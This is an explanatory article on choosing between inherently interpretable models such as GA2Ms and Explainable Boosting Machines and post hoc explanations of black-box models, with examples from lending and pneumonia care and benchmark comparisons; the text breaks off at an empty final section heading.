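# Inherently interpretable models or post hoc explanation of black boxes: how to choose

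## The two routes and the terms used to compare them

A predictive model is a rule, learned from past cases, that turns facts about a new case into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the label that fits a photograph. Some models are simple enough for a person to read, but others combine so many parts that nobody can follow how they reach an estimate. People who want both good predictions and reasons for them have two routes. They can build a model that a person can read, or they can build whatever model predicts best and use a separate method to explain its predictions. The choice matters most where someone may have to justify, check or contest a single decision, as in lending, medicine and the courts.

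### One refusal by each route

In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a readable model of the risk that an applicant for a home-equity credit line would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. They used about 10,000 anonymized applications, each with 23 facts from a credit bureau. The model sorts these facts into ten groups, such as delinquency (missed payments) and length of credit history. It adds up points within each group, converts each total into a probability, and combines the ten probabilities in a weighted sum that gives the final risk. For one demonstration applicant, the model estimated a risk of 95.2%, and a lender would presumably refuse the application.

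This applicant can see exactly how the model arrived at 95.2%. Delinquency added the most to the final sum (1.973 points), followed by length of credit history (1.947). The largest items in those groups included a recent delinquency on the public record and an average account age of 48 months or less. Applicants can also look up how a different record would have scored. For example, one of the 23 facts is a summary risk score from outside the lender, on which higher is better. A person with a score of 33 receives 1.799 points of risk for it. Raising the score to 60 would change nothing, because the model has no threshold between 33 and 60, but raising it to 65 would remove 0.782 points. An auditor has the full table of points, which covers every possible applicant, and can use it to recompute any refusal, see which facts the model uses, and confirm that a worse payment history never lowers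 the estimated risk.

Suppose the lender had instead used a large collection of decision trees too complex to read. US law still obliges the lender to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that developers have proposed explanation methods to generate these reasons. The applicant would then receive a probability and an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) gives examples of two common types of explanation. One assigns a weight to a fact (being 55 years old contributed 40% towards the rejection). The other describes a change that would have reversed the decision (at 50 or younger, the applicant would have obtained the credit).

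Such reasons depend on choices that the applicant may never hear about. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated a declined applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. When they compared the applicant only with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more similar, revolving credit use contributed most, although neither the applicant's record nor the model had changed. Ranking the terms of a readable model also involves some choice of baseline, but anyone who dislikes the ranking can see every term in the sum and rank them differently.

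An auditor wants to know how the model treats everyone, but an explanation of one refusal concerns only one applicant. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for several popular methods, the set of models that might have produced a single explanation can be as complex as the set of models possible before it was given. To learn more, the auditor needs further information, for instance that the model is fairly simple or that the same explanation holds for similar applicants.

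### Features, readable models and black boxes

A feature is one input variable of a model, such as age or a pixel's brightness. The home-equity model has 23 features, while a model that classifies photographs may have millions.

An inherently interpretable model is one that a person can inspect directly to see how each input affects the prediction. Examples include short decision trees, point systems and the GA2M, which adds up one curve for each feature and some terms for pairs of features. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin doubts that any single definition could serve every field. Rudin writes that, in practice, builders make a model interpretable by restricting its form, for example by allowing only a few features or by requiring that risk always rise with debt.

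People understand only the inputs and outputs of a black-box model. Rudin attributes this to two causes, that the model is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or that it is secret. A model can be both. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, draws on more than 130 factors, and its owner treats the calculation as a trade secret. Judging by its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand the calculation if the company published it. Publishing a huge neural network would help much less, though outsiders would at least know which features it uses and could run experiments on it. With a secret model, they may be unable even to submit test cases.

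Secrecy also makes the explanations that come with a credit score less useful. Chen and colleagues describe how a credit agency with a proprietary formula might send a customer two notices together, praising them for using little credit and warning that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. The customer cannot tell whether to borrow more or less without seeing the formula.

In post hoc explanation, a separate method produces an account of a model after it has been trained. The account may be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's general behaviour. It is often a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one either everywhere or near one case. Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how closely an explanation reproduces the behaviour of the model it explains. The question of fidelity does not arise for an inherently interpretable model, because people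 can read the model that makes the prediction. Both routes describe the model, not the causes of the outcomes it predicts. For example, a lender's model may raise its risk estimate when a customer opens a new account, but this does not show that opening accounts causes people to default.

### Boosted trees, neural networks and measures of accuracy

Gradient-boosted trees are the usual black box for data in tables. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about features that ends in a number. To build a boosted model, the training program starts from a crude guess such as the average, fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the guess, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used software for this. One small tree is easy to read, but the sum is hard to interpret because the same feature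 appears in many trees alongside different features, so its effect on the prediction can vary with all of them.

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) wrote out this arithmetic for a toy network in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. One unit multiplied the inputs −85 and −17 by −0.21 and 0.05, subtracted 0.58 from the sum and passed on 16.42. Another unit's total was −112.91, so it passed on zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on known cases. Each sum is easy, but large networks have millions or billions of weights, and their inner units rarely correspond to anything that has a name.

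Researchers often compare the accuracy of models that sort cases into two classes by their AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The home-equity model of Chen and colleagues had an AUC of 0.806, so given a random borrower who defaulted and a random one who did not, it would assign the higher risk to the defaulter about 81 times in 100. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every estimated risk would leave it unchanged. A model with a high AUC can therefore still give badly wrong probabilities.

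For models that predict a quantity, such as a price, the common measure is R², the share of variance in the target that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average)

An R² of 0.8 means the model's squared error is a fifth of the squared error from always predicting the average. A perfect model scores 1, and a poor one can score below 0 on new data.

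### Two tests of intelligibility

Accuracy has agreed measures, but intelligibility has none. Two tests recur in the literature, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same model.

The stricter test is simulatability. In Lipton's version (*The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, 2018), a person should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. Whether a model passes depends heavily on its size. Lipton points out that a linear model with very many features, or a very deep decision tree, may be less transparent in this sense than a compact neural network.

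Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, prefer a what-if test. They call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change in a feature will change the output (and can reliably alter that response if it is wrong). Their example is a classifier that judges whether a passage of text is positive or negative in tone from the words it contains. The model holds one weight per word and adds up the weights of the words present:

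score = constant + (weight of word 1 × its count) + (weight of word 2 × its count) + …

The classifier fails the test of simulatability because, with thousands of words in the vocabulary, nobody could keep the model in mind or add up a long passage by hand in reasonable time. It passes the what-if test easily. Deleting one occurrence of "dreadful" changes the score by exactly the weight of "dreadful", and replacing it with "dull" changes the score by the difference between the two weights. The reader needs only one or two weights because, in a sum, no word alters the effect of another. The reader cannot tell from those weights alone whether the verdict on the passage would flip, because that also depends on how close the total already was to the dividing line, though a computer can supply the total.

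Weld and Bansal observe that anyone who can simulate a model can also answer what-if questions about it, but that someone who can answer such questions can't necessarily simulate the model. Simulation is enough in principle because one can run the calculation twice. Slack and colleagues tested both tasks on 1,000 people recruited online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a basic check and reported a full effort. Participants worked out a model's yes-or-no output for one input and then gave its output for a slightly altered input, so guessing would have been right half the time. For the second task, participants using the two arithmetical models could see their earlier workings but had no blanks in which to redo them.

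| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) | 64% | 62% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% |

For the network, the 54% was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. People could often follow its arithmetic when a form led them through it, but this gave them little sense of how its output would respond to a change. The modest result for logistic regression is partly due to the question, which asked for the new verdict rather than the direction or size of the change, as Weld and Bansal have in mind. The study also used invented data with at most five features, labelled only with letters, and the researchers regard success on such tasks as a minimum that any interpretable model should meet. The same two tasks can also test post hoc explanations, by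 measuring whether people predict a model's output better after seeing one. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) did this, calling the tasks forward and counterfactual simulation.

Additive models such as the GA2M fit the what-if test better than they fit simulatability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) classes them as "decomposable", Lipton's term for models whose parts each make sense on their own, even if the whole is too large to take in. Lipton warns that the features themselves must be meaningful, which rules out models built on anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. Lipton also warns that the weights can shift with the choice of features. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

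### Two positions on when to use which route

Weld and Bansal tie the choice to the number and kind of features. They say that a builder with a medium number of features that people can understand can confidently use a GA2M or a similar model and get both good performance and intelligibility. With thousands or millions of features, they say, the builder will probably have to use a black box such as a deep neural network or boosted trees to get the performance needed, and post hoc explanation may then be the only way to help people understand it. They accept that such an explanation differs from how the model works, and they propose making explanations interactive so that users can ask follow-up questions until they are satisfied. They don't say how many features count as "medium", so their rule leaves open what to do with a few hundred.

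Rudin, who also co-authored the home-equity model, argues that for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, builders should use inherently interpretable models and stop relying on explanations of black boxes. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off, especially for structured data with meaningful features, and reports never having encountered a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Rudin also suggests a legal rule for certain high-stakes decisions that would bar anyone from deploying a black box if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker alternative would require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

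For tabular data with a few dozen meaningful features, the two positions lead to much the same choice. They differ on high-stakes problems with very many features, such as building a model that reads chest X-rays to guide treatment. A builder following Weld and Bansal's rule would probably train a deep neural network and explain it afterwards. Rudin would have the builder first try to design a network whose own steps a radiologist can inspect, and believes this is often possible without losing accuracy.

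## How a GA2M is fitted, read and edited

A GA2M keeps the sum of the word-weight classifier but replaces each fixed weight with a curve, and it adds a few terms that depend on two features at once. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), who introduced the model in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, write it as:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome for a case and β₀ is a constant, the intercept. Each fⱼ is a shape function, a curve that shows how much one feature contributes at each of its values. The second sum covers only selected pairs of features. A person can view each pair term as a heat map, a grid whose colours show the contribution of each combination of the two features' values. Without the second sum, the model is a generalized additive model (GAM), which statisticians have used since the 1980s.

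The link function g puts the outcome on a scale where adding contributions makes sense. For a quantity such as a price, g usually leaves the outcome unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, g is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps the probability between 0 and 1 whatever the sum is. Insurers who predict the number of claims often use the logarithm, which turns the sum into a product of factors, one for each feature or pair.

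### From boosted trees to curves

The formula doesn't specify how to find the curves. Older GAMs mostly use splines, which are smooth curves pieced together from polynomials. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) builds its curves from small boosted trees instead. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released it in a free Python package, which they describe in *InterpretML*. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2026) set out the algorithm in detail in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*.

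The program first sorts the values of each continuous feature into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of cases. Lou and colleagues used 256 bins. Each value of a categorical feature, such as a type of car, gets its own bin. Binning saves time and memory because the program only has to consider cutting a feature at the edges of its bins.

Suppose 11% of the patients in a dataset died. Boosting starts by giving every patient a probability of 0.11, so the error (the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the probability) is +0.89 for each patient who died and −0.11 for each survivor. It then fits a small tree to these errors using age alone. If the tree splits at 67 and the errors above that age are positive on average, the program raises the age curve above 67 and lowers it below. A learning rate of about 0.01 keeps each change small. The program then recomputes the errors and repeats the step with the next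 feature, cycling through all of them, often thousands of times, until the error on cases held out of training stops falling.

Unlike ordinary boosting, this stage of an EBM fits each tree to only one feature, so the curves cannot contain interactions. It also cycles through all the features, whether or not the next one is the most useful at that point. Because the steps are so small, the order of the features hardly matters, and the model tends to split an effect between two correlated features.

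The program also averages over many random subsamples of the data, a technique called bagging. Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained EBMs on hospital records of births and explain the two layers of bagging in *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*. In inner bagging, the program fits several trees at each step, each to a different subsample, and combines them. In outer bagging, it repeats the entire training on different subsamples and averages the resulting models. Bosschieter and colleagues set both the number of trees per step and the number of training runs to 25. Averaging makes the curves smoother, and the spread between the outer runs gives the error bars.

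### Finding and fitting the pairs

Once the curves are finished, the program looks for interactions, which are pairs of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. A dataset with 46 features has 1,035 possible pairs, and fitting a detailed heat map for each would take too long, so Lou and colleagues devised FAST, a quick way to rank the pairs.

FAST scores each pair of features by fitting a simple interaction. It makes one cut on each feature, which divides the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average remaining error in each quadrant. It tries every combination of cuts, keeps the one that leaves the smallest sum of squared errors, and ranks the pairs by that sum, smallest first. Suppose the remaining errors average +0.1 for old patients who breathe fast and young patients who breathe slowly, but −0.1 for the other two groups. Adjusting the age curve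 could not remove this pattern, because it would reduce the error for one group of old patients and increase it for the other, and adjusting the breathing curve would fail for the same reason. FAST is quick because it stores running totals for each pair, which let it score any combination of cuts in a few operations.

Lou and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 cases generated from an invented formula with ten features and 11 truly interacting pairs. FAST ranked ten of these pairs at the top but placed the last, a weak one, below a false pair. The whole run took about ten seconds, most of it spent building the curves. A rival method, Grove, ranked all 11 correctly but took almost a week. FAST can also return false pairs when features are correlated. If feature 6 closely tracks feature 1, a real interaction between features 1 and 2 makes features 2 and 6 seem to interact as well. In a test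 with a correlation of 0.95, FAST returned such a false pair, but the pair's weight in the model shrank quickly as boosting continued.

In the last stage of fitting, the program freezes the curves and boosts small trees that split on both features of a chosen pair, fitting them to the curves' remaining errors. The user can set the number of pairs or choose it by checking accuracy on held-out data.

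A fitted GA2M can be read because its trees reduce to lookup tables. Every tree for age splits only on age, so the sum of thousands of them is a step function with one value per bin. The program can store those values and discard the trees. The trees for a pair of features likewise add up to one grid of values. To make a prediction, the program looks up one number for each term and adds them.

### One prediction by hand

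In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a model with three features estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Blood urea nitrogen is a laboratory measure that rises when, for example, the kidneys are failing.

| Term | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.0 |
| Age: 45 | −0.4 |
| Blood urea nitrogen: high | +0.9 |
| Breathing rate: 40 a minute | +0.7 |
| Pair: high blood urea nitrogen with fast breathing | +0.3 |
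| **Total** | **−0.5** |

Applying the inverse link to the total gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 0.38. Without the pair term, the total would be −0.8 and the probability about 0.31.

The pair term adds 0.3 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of death by about 1.35. Its effect on the probability depends on the other terms. Here it adds about 7 percentage points, but for a patient whose other terms came to −3.0 it would add less than 2 (from 4.7% to 6.3%). Pairs also complicate the what-if test. To see how slower breathing would change the prediction for this patient, a reader has to look up the new value both on the breathing curve and on the heat map, in the row for high blood urea nitrogen.

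### What a GA2M cannot represent

A sum of curves and pair terms can't express every pattern. The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) shows what is missing by splitting any function of several features into parts of increasing order:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼₖ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) + …

If the features are independent, one can compute the parts by averaging. The constant f₀ is the overall average of F. The part for feature i is the average of F among cases with a given value of that feature, minus f₀. The part for a pair is the average among cases with two given values, minus f₀ and the two single-feature parts. Higher-order parts follow the same pattern. Every part except f₀ averages zero and is uncorrelated with the others, so the variance of F is the sum of the variances of its parts. A GA2M that includes every pair can represent the constant, the single-feature parts and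 the pairwise parts, but not the higher-order parts.

Take y = x₁ · x₂ · x₃, where each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The overall average of y is 0. Among cases with x₁ = 1, y equals x₂ · x₃, which is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so its average is again 0. Among cases with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, y equals x₃, which also averages 0. The same holds for every other value and pair of values, so all the single-feature and pairwise parts are zero and the entire variance belongs to the three-way part. The best possible GA2M predicts 0 for every case and has an R² of 0. A decision tree three levels deep can ask about each feature in turn, reach one of eight leaves and give the exact answer every time, for an R² of 1. (A training program that picks one split at a time might struggle to find this tree, since the first two splits bring no improvement.)

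This example is the worst case for a GA2M. Suppose instead that the features are 0 or 1, so the product is 1 only when all three conditions hold. For example, a drug might harm only old patients with diabetes and kidney disease. If each condition holds independently for half the patients, the variance of the product is 7/64. The single-feature parts account for 3/64, the pairwise parts for another 3/64 and the three-way part for only 1/64, so a GA2M can reach an R² of 6/7, or about 0.86. Its predictions would still contain errors, but single-feature and pairwise parts can often capture much of a rule that involves three features.

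Whether features interact also depends on the scale. The product of two positive features is an interaction, but its logarithm is a sum of separate terms, log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂. A well-chosen link function can therefore remove some interactions before fitting.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known GA2M grew out of a project in the mid-1990s. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method that produced readable rules had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

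The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct this, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks anyway, because they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care. The project went ahead with logistic regression, where anyone could see and change the weight on asthma.

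Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to one of the project's datasets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and has 46 features from medical histories, physical examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. They trained a GA2M on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model has 56 terms, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features.

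| Model | AUC on the test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.858 |

The GA2M did best, though all five models are within 0.015 of one another. The table doesn't include a neural network. In the original project, neural networks beat logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02, slightly more than the GA2M did.

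The GA2M had also learned the asthma pattern, but its curve visibly dropped for patients with asthma, so a reader could find the pattern without suspecting it in advance. The curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, which the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, have lower risk because they receive earlier and more aggressive care, but they did not confirm this.

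Other curves revealed oddities in the records. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Hospital staff had apparently considered all such rates normal and entered them as 0, the value recorded for 91% of patients. One heat map showed that risk rose with age among patients without cancer, as expected, but was highest for the youngest patients among those with cancer, perhaps because childhood cancers differ from adult ones.

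An expert can repair the asthma term by deleting it or redrawing it. If the term is deleted, asthma neither raises nor lowers the estimate. The average score doesn't shift, because the training program centres every term so that its contributions average zero over the training patients. If the expert instead redraws the term so that asthma raises the estimated risk, they have to decide by how much, with data on few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care. The expert can't judge the repair by accuracy on the test patients either, because those patients received the same care as the training patients. A repair that makes the model safer could therefore lower its AUC.

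Weld and Bansal suggest adding a feature instead, such as whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient. They expect, but did not test, that a retrained model would attribute the low risk to the specialist's care and show that asthma by itself raises the risk. This would work only if the hospitals had recorded such visits and enough asthmatic patients had gone without them for the model to separate the two effects.

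### Editing as a routine

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors and other experts edit a curve on screen, which used to require writing code. The user selects part of the curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line across it, drag it up or down, or force it to keep rising or falling. To force a rise, the tool finds the rising curve closest to the original, giving more weight to bins with more patients.

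A physician on the team used the tool on a model that predicts which children should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from the records of 26,564 patients at a large hospital and had an AUC of 0.865. Its temperature curve had the expected U shape, with high risk for both fever and abnormally low temperature, but risk also peaked at about 96°F. There is no physiological reason why 96°F should be more dangerous than 95°F, so the physician drew a straight line across the peak. The physician also flattened a dip between 103°F and 104°F, which might have arisen because doctors delayed treatment to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. Between 104°F and 105.5°F, the physician replaced several small dips with a steady rise, because a child whose temperature fell into one of them might otherwise not have triggered the alarm. The physician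 said that removing unpredictable behavior from a model made it, in their view, much safer.

The tool has safeguards against careless edits. After each change, it recalculates accuracy for everyone and for chosen subgroups, and lists the features on which the affected patients differ most from the rest. For example, an edit aimed at very old patients affects more women than men, because women live longer. The tool also saves every version with a note explaining the change, so users can undo any edit. These checks show how an edit changes the model's fit with past records, but not whether the expert is right that the records are misleading.

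Editing can also make a model fairer. Bosschieter and colleagues point out that leaving race out of a medical model does not necessarily remove bias, because correlated features can stand in for it. They suggest training the model with race included, so that the race curve absorbs the effect instead of the other curves, and then flattening the race curve before anyone uses the model. How well this works depends on how cleanly the program can separate race from the features correlated with it.

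### Correlated features

Such separation can be impossible. Suppose a dataset contains the same measurement twice, and each unit of that measurement adds 1 to the log-odds. The program could assign the whole effect to the first copy or half to each. It could even assign +3 to the first and −2 to the second, which would make the second look protective. All these models give the same predictions whenever the two copies agree.

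Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, but they can come close. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) simulated seven features and an outcome that depended directly on features 1, 5 and 6. Feature 5 was the square of feature 3 plus a little noise. They fitted GAMs whose curves were small neural networks. The typical prediction error was 0.528 with features 1, 5 and 6, and 0.539 when feature 3 replaced feature 5. No model could have done much better than 0.5, the level of random noise in the outcome. A person who saw only the second model would conclude that feature 3 mattered and would not learn that feature 5 did. Zhang and colleagues favour showing experts several models of nearly equal accuracy rather than one.

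A feature's curve can change when other features are added to or removed from the model, as the weight on vaccination does in Lipton's example. Caruana and colleagues are therefore cautious about their age curve, which jumps at 67 and again at 86. Retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in activity or health insurance, but they say that either jump could instead reflect overfitting or an unmeasured variable.

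### Several decompositions of one function

Pair terms add another ambiguity, even when the features are independent. A pair term can represent any effect that a single-feature curve can, so part of an effect can move from the curve to the heat map without changing any prediction. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. For example, a function of two yes-or-no features (coded 1 and 0) might equal 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The table gives three ways to write this function as a GA2M.

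| Version | Intercept | Change when either feature alone goes from 0 to 1, by its own curve | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | +1 if both features are 1 |
| B | 0 | +1 | −1 if at least one feature is 1 |
| C | 0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 if the features are equal, −0.25 if they differ |

All three versions give the same output for every input. But a reader of version A would think that neither feature has any effect by itself, while a reader of version B would think that each has a large effect and that the two effects partly cancel.

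Lengerich and colleagues resolve this by purification, which leaves the pair term with only what the single-feature curves cannot express. Each row of the pair table corresponds to a value of one feature. The procedure subtracts each row's average from its entries and adds that average to that feature's curve at the matching value. It then does the same for the columns and repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero. Finally, it moves the average of each curve into the intercept.

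In version A, the row for x₁ = 0 holds 0 and 0, so nothing moves. The row for x₁ = 1 holds 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Moving this average into the x₁ curve at x₁ = 1 leaves −0.5 and +0.5 in the row. The columns now average −0.25 and +0.25, and moving these averages into the x₂ curve leaves +0.25 or −0.25 in every cell of the table. Finally, moving the average of the x₁ curve (0.25) into the intercept gives version C, which is the functional ANOVA decomposition of the function.

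Version C is the only purified form when each feature is 1 in half of all cases, but the averages depend on how common each value is. If x₁ were 1 in 90% of cases, independently of x₂, the purified effect of x₂ would be 0.9 instead of 0.5. The analyst must therefore choose a population to average over, such as the training data or a uniform spread of values. When Lengerich and colleagues trained additive models to imitate COMPAS, the size of the purified effects varied considerably with this choice.

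The ambiguity can be serious in practice. Lengerich and colleagues trained ordinary boosted trees of depth two, which amount to a GA2M fitted in a single stage, on California house prices. The heat map for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification corrected this. An EBM is less prone to the problem because it fits the curves first and then fits the pairs only to what is left. Even then, purification noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen in a model of deaths in intensive care.

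### Different algorithms, different curves

Purification settles how to write down a given function, but different programs can learn different functions from the same data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) fitted several kinds of GAM to the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida to predict reoffending. One was a greedy variant of the EBM that updates the most useful feature at each step instead of cycling through the features in turn. Another used splines, and a third, called FLAM, penalizes every change in a curve, which favors flat curves. Their AUCs were all between 0.742 and 0.745. The greedy EBM showed no effect of race, while the spline model showed a strong one. FLAM showed no effect of time in custody, but in the spline model risk rose steeply with it.

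A model with a flat curve for race may still depend on race, because a greedy fitting algorithm can use correlated features that carry the same information. The bias is then harder to see. The ordinary EBM, which cycles through all the features during training, did show an effect of race. To look for bias, Chang and colleagues therefore prefer models that spread effects over many features.

Chang and colleagues also argue that trees are better than splines at revealing sudden changes. In data on 24,508 intensive-care patients, the EBM showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332 on a measure of lung function. This value was the average, filled in for patients without a measurement, who were mostly healthier. The spline model smoothed over the drop and distorted the curve around it. The EBM also showed dips in risk near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, which they attribute to doctors treating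 patients more aggressively above these thresholds.

One of their own experiments weakens the second finding. They replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones from a spline model, so that the true blood-pressure curve was smooth, and fitted the GAMs again. The EBM still drew a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The filled-in values independently explain the drop at 332, but the dips in the blood-pressure curve could come partly from the way trees fit data. Across simulations with different true curves, each program tended to recover the kind of curve it draws itself.

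The error bars on an EBM's curves show only how much the curves vary when the same program trains on different subsamples, so they can be narrow around a shape that another program would not produce. Fitting a second kind of GAM to the same data is an easy additional check. If the two models are equally accurate but their curves for a feature differ, the data alone do not show which curve is right.

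## How accurate additive models are on tables of moderate width

A GA2M scored slightly higher than boosted trees on the pneumonia data, but one dataset may happen to suit one kind of model. Benchmarks reduce the effect of luck by running many models on many tables under the same rules. But broad benchmarks often provide little evidence about GA2Ms because they tend to leave out recent interpretable models such as the EBM, as Billa and colleagues point out.

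*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven other models on 20 tables, half with a yes-or-no outcome and half with a numeric one. The other models were linear or logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost and two neural networks, according to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026). Tuning took 68,500 training runs, or about 245 for each model on each table. Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This rules out the view that only black boxes can be accurate, but black boxes could still be slightly more accurate on average. A builder who picks one kind of GAM in advance also can't count on it being as accurate as the best of the seven.

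*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) pooled 143 papers comparing GAMs with neural networks on 430 datasets. Neither kind of model was consistently better on the usual measures, including AUC and R². Networks tended to do better on larger tables and those with more features, though their advantage narrowed over time. A weakness of pooled results is that each research team tunes its models differently and may take more care over the one it favours.

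### The TabArena standings

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a public benchmark that treats all models similarly. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images and datasets without a real prediction task. The remaining tables have 500 to 250,000 training rows. All suit a random split into training and test cases, so the benchmark does not test how models perform when conditions change.

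Most models run once at their default settings and again at 200 random combinations of settings. The EBM's developers provided the range of settings for their model. The standings list up to three versions of each model: the default, the tuned version (the combination that did best on held-out training data) and an ensemble, which is a weighted average of models with different settings.

TabArena ranks the models by Elo, a rating system from chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, the expected share of tables on which it wins is:

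expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss, a win rate of 91%. The rating of a random forest at default settings is fixed at 1,000. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standings as of October 2026, which cover 99 entries.

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 861 | 949 | 988 |
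| EBM | 1,192 | 1,220 | 1,254 |
| XGBoost | 1,209 | 1,336 | 1,359 |
| CatBoost | 1,361 | 1,389 | 1,400 |
| LightGBM | 1,184 | 1,368 | 1,411 |
| Kumo-Tabular (the top tabular foundation model) | 1,957 | – | – |

With tuning and ensembling, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of tables, and XGBoost should beat it on about 65%. The error bars of the EBM (1,215 to 1,290) and LightGBM (1,384 to 1,437) do not overlap, so LightGBM's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The EBM should beat linear models on about 82% of tables. Kumo-Tabular, a network pretrained on other tables, should beat the EBM on about 98%.

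At default settings, the EBM and LightGBM are equally accurate on average. Tuning and ensembling add 227 points to LightGBM but only 63 to the EBM, so LightGBM's lead comes from work that many teams skip. CatBoost, however, should beat the EBM on about 73% of tables even without tuning.

The EBM's top rating also slightly overstates how accurate a readable EBM is. Even the default version in TabArena is an average of eight models, each trained on a different seven-eighths of the training data. When the target is a quantity, an average of GA2Ms is still a GA2M, because one can average the curves. But if the models select different pairs, the average contains all of those pairs, so a reader has more heat maps to study. For a yes-or-no outcome, the average remains a GA2M only if the program averages the log-odds. Averaging the probabilities gives a model that can't be shown as one set of curves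 and heat maps.

### How large the gap is

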